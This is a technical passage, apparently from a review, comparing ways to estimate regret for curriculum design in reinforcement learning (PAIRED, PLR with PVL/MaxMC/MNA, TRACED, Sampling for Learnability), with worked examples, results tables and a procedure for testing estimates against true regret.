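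The difficulty reward therefore seems to explain most of the gain over PAIRED, with the estimate adding a smaller amount on harder sites. The paper reports these comparisons as learning curves rather than final success rates, so the gain can't be divided exactly between the two. The estimate's share is probably even smaller in the key-and-door tasks, where the estimate is often zero.

Some of CoDE's large advantage also depends on careful tuning. When Gur and colleagues raised both thresholds from 0 to 0.2, success on flight booking fell from 95% to 10% with α = 0.8 and to 15% with α = 0.9. They write that CoDE still beats the alternatives at different threshold values, but PAIRED's success rate on that task was higher, at 20%.

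Running more episodes per agent made the results worse, even though it makes each agent's average return more accurate. With six episodes instead of two, success on flight booking fell to between 27% and 34%. One possible reason is that averaging removes the chance differences that keep the estimate above zero when the agents are equally good. Another is that the teacher may have seen fewer levels in the same amount of training.

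In the racing task, Azad and colleagues found that CLUTR, which uses a different level builder, beat PAIRED on all 20 test tracks even with fixed agent roles. CLUTR's two agents also stayed close in ability during training. A better level builder can therefore fix a mismatch between the agents that might otherwise seem to require adding more agents.

Training groups of two, four and eight agents for the same total number of steps, with the difficulty reward unchanged, would show how much a larger population helps. The original PAIRED experiments don't show this, because their population version also used several teachers.

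### Populations in more recent work

Few recent methods appear to use a population's best average return to estimate regret. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* lists two regret estimates as the most common, and neither needs a second agent. Researchers still train populations, but often for other purposes.

*PopuLoRA* (2026) trains language models to solve reasoning problems that other models write. Its teachers and students are LoRA adapters, small sets of trainable weights added to a shared model. Each teacher's reward depends on how often its matched student fails, which a program judges by running the code. An evolutionary step periodically replaces the weakest adapters. The reward doesn't compare the student's score with any other student's, so it measures difficulty for one student rather than regret.

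*COvolve* (2026) also keeps a population of policies, which a language model writes as code. It combines them in a mixture chosen to be robust to all the environments generated so far. The environment builder tries to minimize the policies' reward, and the paper leaves the use of regret to avoid unsolvable levels for future work.

A reference policy has to be good as well as available. *A Minimax Approach to Ad Hoc Teamwork* (2025) trains agents to cooperate with unfamiliar partners. Agents trained on regret, measured against approximate best responses, performed worse overall than agents trained on plain return. The researchers suggest that their best responses may have been too approximate, but they also offer an explanation based on how the choice of scenarios affects learning.

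The recent method closest to the population estimate uses several attempts by one model instead of a group of agents. Ye, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Reinforcement Post-Training Beyond Static Human Prompts*, use it to choose training prompts for a language model. The model writes several responses to each prompt, and a reward model scores them. When the model generates new responses during training, the regret estimate is the best score minus the average. When it trains on responses collected beforehand, the estimate is the best score minus the worst. For scores of 0.8, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3, the first estimate is 0.3 and the second is 0.5.

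The method, called eva, samples prompts in proportion to these estimates and generates variations on them. Ye and colleagues acknowledge that using the best observed response instead of an optimal one introduces a bias, which depends on how far the current model is from optimal.

On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of 500 difficult prompts, eva raised a 9-billion-parameter model's win rate from 51.6% to 60.1% with one training algorithm and from 52.6% to 62.4% with another. Those gains come from the whole method, including the new prompts, so they do not measure the accuracy of the regret estimate.

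## Estimating regret from one agent's own record

An agent trained with PPO already predicts its own return, and the returns it achieves are easy to record. Three scores use this information to estimate regret without a second agent: positive value loss (PVL), Maximum Monte Carlo (MaxMC) and Maximised Negative Advantage (MNA). This saves computation. Mead and colleagues report that a maze training run took about 23.5 hours with PAIRED and 7 hours with PLR, a replay method that uses such scores. But one agent's record contains no evidence that a level is solvable until the agent solves it, so none of the three scores can distinguish L4, the hard but solvable level in the running example, from the impossible L5.

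### Predicted values and advantages

The value function V gives the expected return from a given point in an episode if the agent keeps following its current policy. PPO trains a neural network to predict it. In a maze, the prediction can depend only on what the agent has seen so far, so two mazes that look the same at the start get the same predicted value at first.

The temporal-difference error compares the predictions before and after a single step:

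$$\delta_t=r_t+\gamma V(s_{t+1})-V(s_t).$$

It is positive if the step went better than predicted and negative if it went worse. Adding up these errors over the rest of the episode gives an estimate of the advantage, which is how much better the agent did from step t than its policy does on average:

$$\hat A_t=\sum_{k=t}^{T-1}(\gamma\lambda)^{k-t}\,\delta_k .$$

The constant λ, between 0 and 1, sets how much the later steps count. If λ is 1, the value predictions for later steps cancel out, and the advantage is the return the agent got from step t onwards minus the predicted value at step t. Smaller values of λ rely more on the predictions, which makes the estimate less noisy but more affected by errors in them.

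Suppose an agent starts a two-step episode with no discounting and predicts a return of 0.2. After one step it sees something promising and predicts 0.8, but then it runs out of time and earns nothing. The temporal-difference errors are 0.6 and −0.8. With full-length returns, the advantages are −0.2 and −0.8, because the agent earned 0 after predicting 0.2 and then 0.8.

### How each score replaces the two returns

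PVL averages the advantages over the episode after setting the negative ones to zero:

$$\mathrm{PVL}=\frac1T\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\max(0,\hat A_t).$$

MaxMC uses the highest return the agent has achieved on the level at any point in training:

$$\mathrm{MaxMC}=\frac1T\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\big(R_{\max}-V(s_t)\big).$$

MNA starts from a lower bound on the true regret. Suppose the level has no random events and the predicted values are exact. In the two-step episode, a policy could repeat the agent's first action, reach the promising point and then continue as the agent does. It would earn 0.8 on average, so the optimal policy must earn at least 0.8. The agent's own expected return from the start is 0.2, so its regret is at least 0.6. In general, write W(t, j) for the rewards collected in the j steps after step t plus the predicted value at the end of them, all discounted back to step t. The bound is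 then

$$\mathrm{Regret}\ \ge\ \max_{0\le j\le T} W(0,j)-V(s_0).$$

Mead and colleagues change this bound in several ways to get a practical score. They replace the agent's predicted value with what it had n steps later, which reduces the bias from a wrong prediction but adds noise. This gives

$$G_t^{(n)}=\max_{0\le j\le n}W(t,j)-W(t,n),$$

which is how far the agent ended up below the best point it had reached. They average this over different values of n, with weights (1 − λ)λⁿ, and then over every step of the episode. Averaging over all steps worked better in their experiments than using the first step alone. Finally, they set the score to zero if the agent has never solved the level.

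With full-length returns, the three scores make these substitutions:

| Score | In place of the optimal return | In place of the agent's own return |
|---|---|---|
| PVL | Return in the current episode, if it beats the prediction | Predicted value |
| MaxMC | Best return so far on the level | Predicted value |
| MNA | Best combination of reward and predicted value along the episode | Return in the current episode |

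In the failed two-step episode, PVL is 0 because both advantages are negative. If the agent has solved the level before, its best return is 1 and MaxMC is the average of 0.8 and 0.2, which is 0.5. If it has never solved the level, MaxMC is the average of −0.2 and −0.8, which is −0.5. MNA is 0.8 before the solvability rule, because the highest value from either step was 0.8 and the agent received no reward. The rule keeps the 0.8 if the agent has solved the level before and sets it to 0 otherwise.

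PVL also depends on λ. If λ were 0.5, the first advantage would be 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, because the early rise in the prediction would count for more than the later fall. PVL would then be 0.1 even though the episode failed.

### What the scores measure on average

The averages in this part are calculated from the definitions and are not published results. They assume full-length returns, no discounting, and a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure.

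Suppose the agent solves a level with probability p and predicts p throughout the episode. PVL is 1 − p after a success, because every advantage is 1 − p, and 0 after a failure, so its average is p(1 − p). MNA is 0 after a success, because the agent ended at its best point, and p after a failure, so its average is also p(1 − p). MaxMC is 1 − p on a level the agent has solved before. If the level has no random events, this value equals the true regret.

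With accurate predictions, PVL and MNA both have the same average as the learnability score, although PVL gets all of it from successes and MNA from failures. These averages can differ slightly when the predictions change during an episode. Suppose the agent in the two-step example reaches the promising point a quarter of the time and succeeds from there 80% of the time, while the other route always fails. Its predictions of 0.2 and 0.8 are correct. PVL averages 0.10, MNA 0.115 and MaxMC 0.80, and the true regret is 0.80.

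The scores differ much more when the predictions are wrong. If the agent predicts v throughout but succeeds with probability p, the averages on a previously solved level are

$$\mathrm{PVL}=p(1-v),\qquad \mathrm{MaxMC}=1-v,\qquad \mathrm{MNA}=(1-p)\,v .$$

The table applies this to the five levels in two cases. In the first, the agent correctly predicts its success rate on each level. In the second, it can't tell the levels apart and predicts its average success rate, 0.4, for all of them. The agent has solved L1, L2 and L3 before.

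| Level | True regret | PVL and MNA, accurate | MaxMC, accurate | PVL, same prediction | MaxMC, same prediction | MNA, same prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.1 | 0.54 | 0.6 | 0.04 |
| L2 | 0.7 | 0.21 | 0.7 | 0.18 | 0.6 | 0.28 |
| L3 | 0.2 | 0.16 | 0.2 | 0.48 | 0.6 | 0.08 |
| L4 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.4 | 0 |
| L5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.4 | 0 |

When the prediction is the same everywhere, PVL ranks L1, L2 and L3 in the opposite order to their true regret, and MaxMC gives all three the same score. MNA ranks them correctly. An agent in a partly visible maze is between these two cases, because it starts with little information and learns more as it plays. This suggests that MNA's advantage is greatest on levels that are harder than they look.

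### PVL rewards pleasant surprises

A high PVL means the agent often did better than it predicted, which has little to do with how much better an optimal policy would do. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that the estimate is highly biased because it depends on the agent's current policy, which may be far from optimal. Mead and colleagues note that the agent is more likely to do worse than it predicted on the hardest levels, and PVL discards those results.

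PVL avoids impossible levels because an agent that always fails never does better than it predicted. But it does this by favoring levels where the agent succeeds. Mead and colleagues, citing the 2024 study by Rutherford and colleagues, say that in practice both PVL and MaxMC favor levels with a high success rate. Researchers were still using PVL in August 2026.

### MaxMC depends on past successes

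If the agent succeeds on a level 10% of the time and predicts this correctly, the MaxMC estimate averages 0 after one attempt, 0.24 after four and 0.55 after ten, while the true regret is 0.9. Replay reduces this underestimate for the levels it keeps, because each visit adds another attempt. But a newly generated level can be dropped after a failure, before the agent has made enough attempts to have a good chance of solving it.

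The score also suits tasks where the only reward comes at the end. The best return counts reward from the whole episode, but the predicted value at a later step counts only the reward still to come. Suppose a perfect agent earns 0.5 on each of two steps. It correctly predicts 1 and then 0.5, so MaxMC averages 0.25 although the regret is 0. For tasks with frequent rewards, Jiang and colleagues therefore subtract only the value predicted at the start from the best return, which gives 0 here.

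Discounting can cause a similar error even when the reward comes at the end. *TRACED* (Cho, Im and colleagues, 2025) describes the best return in MaxMC as undiscounted, but the predicted values are discounted. With a discount factor of 0.995 and a limit of 250 steps, an agent that plays perfectly would have a MaxMC of about 0.04 on a 20-step maze and 0.14 on a 100-step maze, although its true regret is 0 on both. The score would therefore favor long mazes that the agent has already mastered.

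MaxMC is also the most sensitive of the three scores to luck. In a lottery with a 10% chance of winning, an agent that has won once gets a MaxMC of 0.9 for as long as the record lasts, compared with 0.09 for PVL and MNA. All three scores overestimate the true regret, which is 0.

The single-agent scores are also positive in the two mazes with an invisible goal, where a correct turn earns 1 and a wrong turn earns −1. If an agent guesses and correctly predicts an average return of 0, its MaxMC is 1 and its PVL averages 0.5. The expected two-agent gap is 0 if both agents guess.

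### MNA inherits errors in the predictions

The lower bound behind MNA holds only if the predicted values are correct. If the agent predicts a value of 0.8 in a maze where the goal is walled in, MNA is 0.8 before the solvability rule is applied, although the true regret is 0. A teacher trained on this score could learn to build impossible mazes that look easy.

The solvability rule prevents this, but it also removes L4. The agent has to solve a level once before MNA can measure how difficult it is.

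The rule also means that MNA is always 0 after one episode on a level, if returns are full-length and every success earns the same reward. If the agent succeeded, there is no shortfall, and if it failed, the rule sets the score to 0. The level needs at least one success and one failure to get a positive score.

In the mazes, MNA is less strict than this. A slow success earns less reward than a quick one, so the agent can solve a maze and still earn less than it had predicted. Mead and colleagues also set λ to 0.95, so the average comparison spans only 19 steps. A successful episode can therefore have a positive score if the predicted value fell for a while. This setting also makes the score depend more on the predictions and less on the actual result.

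### Replay compared with PAIRED in 2021

Jiang and colleagues made the first major comparison of PAIRED with replay based on single-agent regret estimates. The replay method, PLR, originally scored levels by the average absolute difference between predicted and estimated values. In the simple case where the agent predicts v throughout, this equals PVL plus MNA without the solvability rule. An impossible level can therefore score highly if the agent is too optimistic. Jiang and colleagues replaced this score with PVL or MaxMC, warning that the old one could favor policies with highly variable results.

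Robust PLR changes PLR so that the agent no longer learns from newly generated levels. The agent plays a new random level only so that the program can score it, and learns only from levels that the program replays from its store. As with REPAIRED, the minimax-regret guarantee assumes that the program selects levels by true regret, so it doesn't cover selection by PVL or MaxMC.

In the maze experiments, the program samples levels mostly by the rank of their scores, so adding the same amount to every score wouldn't change the sampling. If the weights depend on inverse rank, the maze settings give the top level about ten times the weight of the second. Scores therefore need to be most accurate near the top of the ranking. Another part of the sampling rule favors levels the agent hasn't played recently.

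In the mazes with up to 25 walls, Robust PLR used MaxMC. It did better than PAIRED on all eight test mazes, by between 0.1 and 0.7 in average return:

| Test maze | PAIRED | Robust PLR |
|---|---|---|
| Sixteen Rooms | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| Sixteen Rooms 2 | 0.0 | 0.7 |
| Labyrinth | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Labyrinth 2 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Large Corridor | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| Maze | 0.0 | 0.6 |
| Maze 2 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Perfect Maze | 0.0 | 0.6 |

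Training PAIRED for longer did not close the gap. Both versions of PLR surpassed PAIRED's published 3-billion-step results in well under 250 million steps. Each PLR run also took about 100 hours, compared with 160 for PAIRED.

Robust PLR used PVL as its replay score in the racing task, where it averaged 534 and PAIRED averaged 19. The original PLR used the same score but also learned from new tracks, and it reached 408. The 126-point difference therefore comes from restricting learning to replayed tracks.

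Replay worked much better than PAIRED in these tasks, but this doesn't show that MaxMC and PVL estimate regret better than the two-agent gap does. The methods also differ in how they produce levels. Robust PLR draws them from a random generator, whereas PAIRED has to train a teacher to build them, and Jiang and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may be a poor way to train that teacher. Even random levels led to better results than PAIRED in both tasks.

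For the mazes, Jiang and colleagues tried both PVL and MaxMC and kept the score that did better on three validation mazes, which were also among the eight test mazes. They tuned PAIRED's settings on the same three mazes, so this probably didn't favor replay much. But the number of walls made a large difference. With up to 50 walls and 500 million steps, training on random levels worked about as well as replay, and agents trained either way could solve almost all the test mazes.

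### Testing MNA in mazes with keys

The experiments by Mead and colleagues isolate the effect of the score better, because they run the same replay methods, PLR and ACCEL, with PVL, MaxMC and MNA. ACCEL also edits stored levels. The first task was the ordinary maze. The second added a key and a locked door, and in every test maze for this task the agent had to fetch the key and unlock the door to reach the goal. Neither step earned a separate reward.

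Each training run on these two tasks had 30,000 updates of 131,072 steps, or about 3.9 billion steps. This is far more than the 250 million in the 2021 comparison, and the longer training may help explain why random levels did so well in ordinary mazes.

A third task was Sokoban, a puzzle in which the agent pushes boxes to storage locations. The training levels were 9 by 9 tiles with 15 walls and one to ten boxes, and the test set had 20 hand-designed puzzles. The table shows the share of test levels solved, averaged over eight runs.

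| Method and score | Ordinary mazes | Mazes with keys | Sokoban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random levels | 0.76 | 0.52 | 0.00 |
| PLR with PVL | 0.75 | 0.03 | 0.13 |
| PLR with MaxMC | 0.83 | 0.29 | 0.36 |
| PLR with MNA | 0.92 | 0.84 | 0.36 |
| ACCEL with PVL | 0.87 | 0.45 | 0.16 |
| ACCEL with MaxMC | 0.86 | 0.72 | 0.51 |
| ACCEL with MNA | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.21 |

The differences in ordinary mazes are modest. With ACCEL, MNA leads the other two scores by 0.04 or 0.05, with standard errors between 0.01 and 0.03. The choice of score matters far more in mazes with keys, where PLR solved 84% of test episodes with MNA and 3% with PVL. Training on random levels gave a success rate of 52%, which was better than PLR with either PVL or MaxMC.

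The arithmetic above suggests a likely explanation. Few random mazes require the key, and the agent can't see at the start whether the door blocks the only route, so its prediction mainly reflects the easier mazes. When it does need the key, it will probably score below that prediction. This gives the maze a low PVL and, if the agent has solved it at least once, a high MNA. Mead and colleagues did not measure the prediction errors directly, so this is still a hypothesis.

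Mead and colleagues write that MNA consistently improves existing methods, but Sokoban is an exception. There, MaxMC did as well as MNA with PLR and much better with ACCEL, solving 51% compared with 21%. Four of the 20 test puzzles were not solved by any method. Most random Sokoban levels are impossible, because a single unreachable box makes a level unsolvable, and many of the solvable ones are probably hard. Mead and colleagues suggest that MaxMC may be the better score when a large share of the levels with positive scores are already difficult.

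The Sokoban results also show that a replay method's performance depends on more than the score it uses to choose levels. With MaxMC as the score, ACCEL did considerably better than PLR. One of ACCEL's edits adds or removes a box together with a storage location, so it can raise the difficulty in small steps.

### Using the scores to train a teacher

A learned teacher optimizes a regret estimate more strongly than replay does. Replay can only choose among levels that a random generator or editor produces, while a teacher trained on the estimate learns to generate levels that raise it, including levels where the estimate is wrong.

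Mead and colleagues tested this with DEGen, a method in which the teacher builds each maze while the agent explores it, so the teacher can be rewarded throughout the episode. Agents trained using DEGen with MNA solved 96% of ordinary test mazes, 93% of mazes with keys and 49% of Sokoban puzzles. With PVL or MaxMC, DEGen usually did worse than random levels in both kinds of maze, and never better. This is strong evidence that the score matters in this setting, since the rest of the method stayed the same.

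The advantage over replay grew with the size of the training mazes. The next table shows results on the same tests for agents trained on three sizes of maze with keys. All the methods used MNA, and agents trained on the two larger sizes received half as many updates as those trained on the smallest.

| Training size | PLR | ACCEL | DEGen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 by 13 | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| 17 by 17 | 0.77 | 0.57 | 0.78 |
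| 21 by 21 | 0.43 | 0.31 | 0.80 |

PLR and DEGen did equally well on 17 by 17 mazes. DEGen was clearly better only on the largest mazes, probably because random generation produces too few mazes of that size that require the key. DEGen also took almost four times as long to run as PLR, which is hard to justify for small mazes.

MNA was not enough to make an ordinary teacher work when it had to build the whole maze before the agent started. Success rates were only 34% in ordinary mazes and 8% in mazes with keys, far below the results for random levels. Mead and colleagues attribute this to a lack of variety in the mazes and to the difficulty of working out which of the teacher's choices raised the score.

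This teacher is also useful for comparing MNA with an antagonist, because it has the same design as the PAIRED teacher in the code library that Mead and colleagues used. They report that in ordinary mazes, agents trained with PAIRED performed about as well as agents trained on random levels, which solved 76%. The two-agent gap therefore seems to have been a much better reward than MNA for a teacher of this kind. The comparison is indirect, because the paper gives PAIRED's results as learning curves and does not present them as a test of the two estimates.

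PAIRED did extremely badly in mazes with keys, and Mead and colleagues blame the antagonist. The antagonist trained on the same levels as the protagonist, so if neither had learned to use the key, both failed the mazes that required it. The gap between them was then close to zero, and the teacher got almost no reward for building more of these mazes. This is an example of the antagonist shortfall, though the experiment doesn't measure the shortfall.

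### Adding errors in predicting what happens next

TRACED, the method that Cho and colleagues propose, adds a second term to PVL. A separate neural network learns to predict the agent's next observation from its current one and its action. The average error of these predictions over an episode is the transition error, E, and the score is

$$\mathrm{PVL}+\alpha E,$$

where α sets the weight of the new term. The experiments used α = 1 in mazes and 1.5 for a simulated two-legged walker.

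The argument for the new term starts from the regret of a single action. Let V*(s) be the best expected return from state s, and Qπ(s, a) the agent's expected return if it takes action a there and then follows its policy. Cho and colleagues add and subtract a learned estimate of the best return, V̂*(s):

$$V^*(s)-Q^\pi(s,a)=\big[V^*(s)-\hat V^*(s)\big]+\big[\hat V^*(s)-Q^\pi(s,a)\big].$$

They equate the first bracket with PVL and split the second into a difference in immediate reward and a difference in future value. The future-value term depends on a learned model of how the level behaves, so they argue that the score should include the model's error.

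However, the true regret does not depend on the learned model. Suppose the best return is 1 and the agent's action also leads to a return of 1, so its regret is 0. If a bad model estimates the best return as 0.4, the first bracket is 0.6 and the second is −0.6. The model's error appears in both brackets with opposite signs, so it cancels out. TRACED adds measures of error, so its score can be high in this case even though the agent is playing perfectly.

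Cho and colleagues also say they prove that the transition error is an upper bound on the part of the future-value difference that comes from the model. Even if the bound holds, a large transition error doesn't imply a large error in value. Suppose one level has a bound of 0.5 and an actual error in value of 0.1, while another has 0.3 for both. Ranking levels by transition error would put the first level ahead, even though its actual error is smaller.

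What the network measures differs from what the argument needs in two further ways. First, the future-value term involves the model's prediction for the best action, but the transition error comes from the actions the agent took. Second, an error in predicting an observation can be large without affecting the return, for example if the network gets several irrelevant walls wrong. An error about a single tile can matter much more if that tile contains the goal.

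The transition error may still help identify unfamiliar levels. Unlike the other scores, it can be positive on a level the agent has never solved, so L4 could get some attention, but so could the impossible L5. Cho and colleagues acknowledge that the signal becomes noisy when levels contain a lot of randomness. Some prediction error would then remain however long the network trained.

### How much the transition error helped

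TRACED is otherwise based on ACCEL, but it also adds a measure called Co-Learnability. This is how much the estimated difficulty of replayed levels falls after the agent trains on a given level, and TRACED uses it to favor levels that seem to help with others. Any improvement over ACCEL could therefore come from either addition.

After 10,000 updates, TRACED solved an average of 66% of episodes on 12 test mazes over ten runs, compared with 54% for ACCEL and 45% for Robust PLR. It took about 6% longer to train than ACCEL. Cho and colleagues emphasize that TRACED's score after 10,000 updates also beat the other methods' scores after 20,000, but Robust PLR had reached 65% by then, and the standard errors are 3 or 4 percentage points. They report TRACED's main results only at 10,000 updates because, in longer single runs, the performance of both TRACED and ACCEL fluctuated after peaking.

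With the walker, TRACED found difficult terrain sooner than ACCEL. After 10,000 updates, 14.6% of TRACED's stored levels had at least two severe obstacles, while ACCEL had no such levels even after 20,000.

The paper gives two sets of results for removing each addition from TRACED in the mazes. In one, it removes the component, and in the other, it sets the component's weight to zero. These should amount to the same thing, but the success rates are quite different:

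| Version | Component removed | Weight set to zero |
|---|---|---|
| Full TRACED | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Without transition error | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Without Co-Learnability | 0.65 | 0.50 |

In the first set, the transition error accounts for most of the improvement. In the second, Co-Learnability contributes more. Variation between runs may explain part of the disagreement, since the standard errors are as large as 0.10. The transition error seems to help in both sets, but it's unclear by how much.

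The walker results also support including it. The average return, out of a maximum of 300, was 50 for ACCEL, 62 with Co-Learnability alone, 78 with the transition error alone and 90 with both. The standard errors of 11 to 18 again make the individual contributions uncertain.

When Cho and colleagues raised α, the weight on the transition error, from 1 to 100 in the mazes, the success rate fell from 70% to 7%. At that weight, the program chose levels almost entirely by how badly the network predicted their transitions.

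## Testing an estimate before trusting it

In a small maze, a planner can calculate the optimal return that PAIRED has to estimate, so researchers can compare an estimate of regret with the true value there before relying on it in environments where the optimal return is unknown. A good estimate should rank levels roughly as true regret does, and training on the levels it ranks highest should improve the agent on levels it has never seen. Both properties need checking, because exact regret ranks levels perfectly by definition and still led to poor training in the mazes with an invisible goal.

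### A test procedure

1. Choose an environment where a program can find the optimal return. In a maze, a shortest-path program is enough. For control tasks with very few variables, a solver can divide the possible states into a grid, though *Solving Parameter-Robust Avoid Problems with Unknown Feasibility using Reinforcement Learning* points out that this becomes intractable as the number of dimensions grows.
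2. Collect levels from the random generator and from the teacher, and add some hard ones that the planner can solve.
3. Save copies of the agents early, midway and late in training. The two-agent gap, for example, can be mostly noise early on and zero everywhere once the protagonist catches up with a stuck antagonist.
4. On each level, measure true regret over many episodes. With 100 episodes, the standard error of a success rate is at most 0.05. Calculate each estimate from only as many episodes as it would get in training.
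5. Compare the ranking by each estimate with the ranking by true regret, over all levels and at the top.
6. Look separately at the levels that no agent has solved.
7. Train copies of the same agent on the levels that each estimate ranks highest, with the same amount of computation, and test them on held-out levels. Include random levels and exact regret for comparison.

True regret and the estimates should be computed from separate episodes. Otherwise, an unlucky run by the protagonist raises both numbers, and the estimate looks more accurate than it is.

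### Ranking the five levels

The table applies the ranking step to the running example, with the two-agent gap and the flexible estimate calculated from success rates.

| Level | True regret | Two-agent gap | Flexible estimate | Learnability score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0.09 |
| L2 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.21 |
| L3 | 0.2 | −0.5 | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| L4 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| L5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

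Five levels make ten pairs. Kendall's tau, a simple measure of agreement, is the number of pairs in the right order minus the number in reverse order, divided by the total number of pairs. It is 1 for a perfect ranking and −1 for a completely reversed one.

| | Two-agent gap | Flexible estimate | Learnability score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs in the right order | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| Pairs reversed | 3 | 2 | 3 |
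| Pairs tied | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| Kendall's tau | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| True regret of the top choice | 0.7 | 0.45 on average | 0.7 |

L2 and L3 tie for the top score under the flexible estimate, so the table gives their average. Learnability ranks the levels best, and its ranking would be perfect without L4. Even without L4, the gap would put L3 below both L1 and the impossible L5.

This result depends on which levels are in the test. If a sixth level were solvable but the protagonist succeeded only 10% of the time, its true regret would be 0.9, but its learnability would be 0.09, the same as L1's, which the protagonist has nearly mastered. A test set without rarely solved levels would miss this error.

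The last row of the table also gives a lower limit on one term in a bound on worst-case regret. Suppose the teacher's choice always has a true regret within η of the highest available, and training brings the agent within ε of the lowest regret achievable against that teacher. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that the agent's worst-case regret is then at most ε + η above the minimum. Here the gap and learnability both choose L2, so η is at least 0.3. A test can only give a lower limit because η has to cover every policy the agent might have, and the test covers only a few saved copies.

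### Levels that nobody solves

A planner can divide the never-solved levels into solvable ones like L4 and impossible ones like L5. All three estimates give both kinds a score of zero. If 95 of 100 never-solved levels are impossible, zero is the right score for those 95 and the worst possible score for the other five. An average over all 100 would look good, even though those five may have the highest regret in the test. It is therefore better to report the solvable and impossible levels separately.

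Whether a level counts as never solved also depends on how often the agents have tried it. An agent with a 1% chance of success fails ten times in a row about 90% of the time.

### What "No Regrets" measured

Rutherford and colleagues ran a partial version of this test in 2024, using success rate instead of exact regret. They wanted to know why replay methods did no better than training on random levels in a navigation task with several robots.

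In the task, called JaxNav, a robot half a metre wide must reach a goal on an 11 by 11 metre map, with walls covering up to 60% of it. The robot receives laser distance readings, the direction of its goal and its own speed, and controls how fast it drives and turns. It gets a reward of 4 for reaching the goal and a penalty of 4 for a collision, with smaller rewards and penalties along the way.

They took their best agent trained with PLR and MaxMC in the single-robot version, ran it on random levels, and selected 2,500 of them, spread evenly over ten bands of success rate from 0 to 1. They then ran the agent again on these levels and compared the average PVL, MaxMC and learnability scores with its success rate.

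MaxMC correlated slightly with success rate and not at all with learnability. PVL correlated weakly with learnability, but it varied so much that many levels the agent had mastered scored as highly as levels it solved only sometimes. The results were similar when the researchers used the agent's return instead of its success rate. They suspect that the agent's value predictions were poor because it could see so little of the map.

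They conclude that these scores track success rate rather than regret. They inferred the part about regret, since they never plotted the scores against exact regret. The inference is reasonable for solvable levels, where regret generally falls as success rises. But the lowest success band can mix impossible levels with solvable ones, and the two have very different regrets.

A weak correlation doesn't prove that two quantities are unrelated, because correlation measures how well a straight line fits. For example, the success rate p completely determines p(1−p), but p(1−p) rises and then falls as p increases, so the correlation between them is zero when success rates are evenly spread. The plots also cover just one agent at one point in training.

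The levels that the replay methods stored are stronger evidence, because Rutherford and colleagues averaged these figures over training and over three runs:

| Stored levels | Average success rate | Average learnability |
|---|---|---|
| PLR with PVL | 0.85 | 0.01 |
| PLR with MaxMC | 0.84 | 0.02 |
| ACCEL with PVL | 0.94 | 0.01 |
| ACCEL with MaxMC | 0.97 | 0.01 |
| Selected by learnability | 0.59 | 0.22 |

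Learnability can be at most 0.25. Random levels averaged 0.01, and by this measure the replay methods' stored levels were hardly better.

A noisy score can produce this result when most levels are easy. Suppose the agent has mastered 95% of random levels, and noise gives 5% of those a high score. Even if half of the remaining levels get a high score, about two thirds of the high-scoring levels will be ones the agent has mastered. So one should also run the ranking test on levels in the proportions the generator produces.

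### How Sampling for Learnability works

Rutherford and colleagues' alternative, Sampling for Learnability (SFL), measures success rates directly. With its default settings, it works as follows:

1. Generate 5,000 random levels and run the current agent on each for 2,000 steps, without training it.
2. Calculate the agent's success rate p on each level and score the level as p(1−p).
3. Keep the 1,000 levels with the highest scores.
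4. Train the agent for 50 rounds on batches of 256 levels, half drawn from the stored levels and half newly generated.
5. Discard the stored levels and start again.

SFL's settings varied by task. In JaxNav, it kept only 100 levels and trained exclusively on them. In mazes, it generated 25,000 levels at a time.

The formula comes from earlier work by Tzannetos and colleagues. The agent has probability p of getting a successful episode to learn from, and its success rate can improve by at most 1 − p, so the product p(1 − p) roughly measures expected improvement. Tzannetos and colleagues proved that, in two simple learning settings, choosing the level with the highest product gives the greatest expected improvement at each step.

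SFL needs several episodes per level. If it measures p from n episodes, the score averages (n − 1)/n times the true value, so with a single episode it is always zero.

The extra episodes take little time on a fast simulator, because SFL runs them in parallel and doesn't compute training updates from them. In mazes, finding levels took 2.2 seconds of a 38-second iteration. On a slow simulator or a physical robot, running the extra episodes could be impractical.

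### Evaluation on the worst levels

Rutherford and colleagues argue that a few hand-designed test levels are an arbitrary sample and don't show whether an agent is robust. They instead generated 10,000 random solvable levels and ran each agent ten times on every one. For each agent, they took the share of levels on which it did worst, ran it again on those, and reported its average success rate, a measure called conditional value at risk (CVaR).

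The second run matters because picking the levels with the lowest scores in the first run also picks levels where the agent was unlucky. Suppose an agent succeeds 90% of the time on every level. If it plays ten episodes on each, the 1% of levels with the lowest scores would show an average success rate of about 58%. Running those levels again would bring the average back to 90%.

CVaR can miss problems with a feature that is very rare in random levels, such as a necessary key, because even the worst 1% may include few levels that have it. A set of hand-designed levels can test for the feature directly, so it is worth using both.

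In single-robot JaxNav, all the methods had similar success rates across all the random levels, but SFL did better on the worst levels for a wide range of cutoffs. Scoring only solvable levels, by one minus the success rate, was the only alternative that matched SFL on both the worst levels and the hand-designed set.

With four robots, SFL beat every replay method on 100 random maps and on hand-designed maps with up to ten robots. Each method ran for the same number of training updates rather than the same amount of time. On one type of graphics card, an SFL run took about 25 hours and an ACCEL run about 18.

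In ordinary mazes, most methods did about equally well on the hand-designed set, but SFL was clearly better on the worst random levels. That advantage disappeared on easier mazes with at most 30 walls instead of 60. SFL also did better than PLR and training on random levels in XLand-Minigrid, which has 3 million tasks with different rules and goals, and it used the same computing time as PLR there.

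These comparisons change both the score and the method of choosing levels, so Rutherford and colleagues also swapped scores within each method. PLR and ACCEL did better with learnability than with MaxMC, and SFL did worse when it used PVL. The score therefore accounts for at least part of the gain.

### Learnability and regret are different goals

If a level is solvable, has no random events and gives a reward of 1 for success, the agent's true regret is 1 − p. Learnability is then regret multiplied by the success rate:

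$$p(1-p)=p\times\mathrm{Regret}.$$

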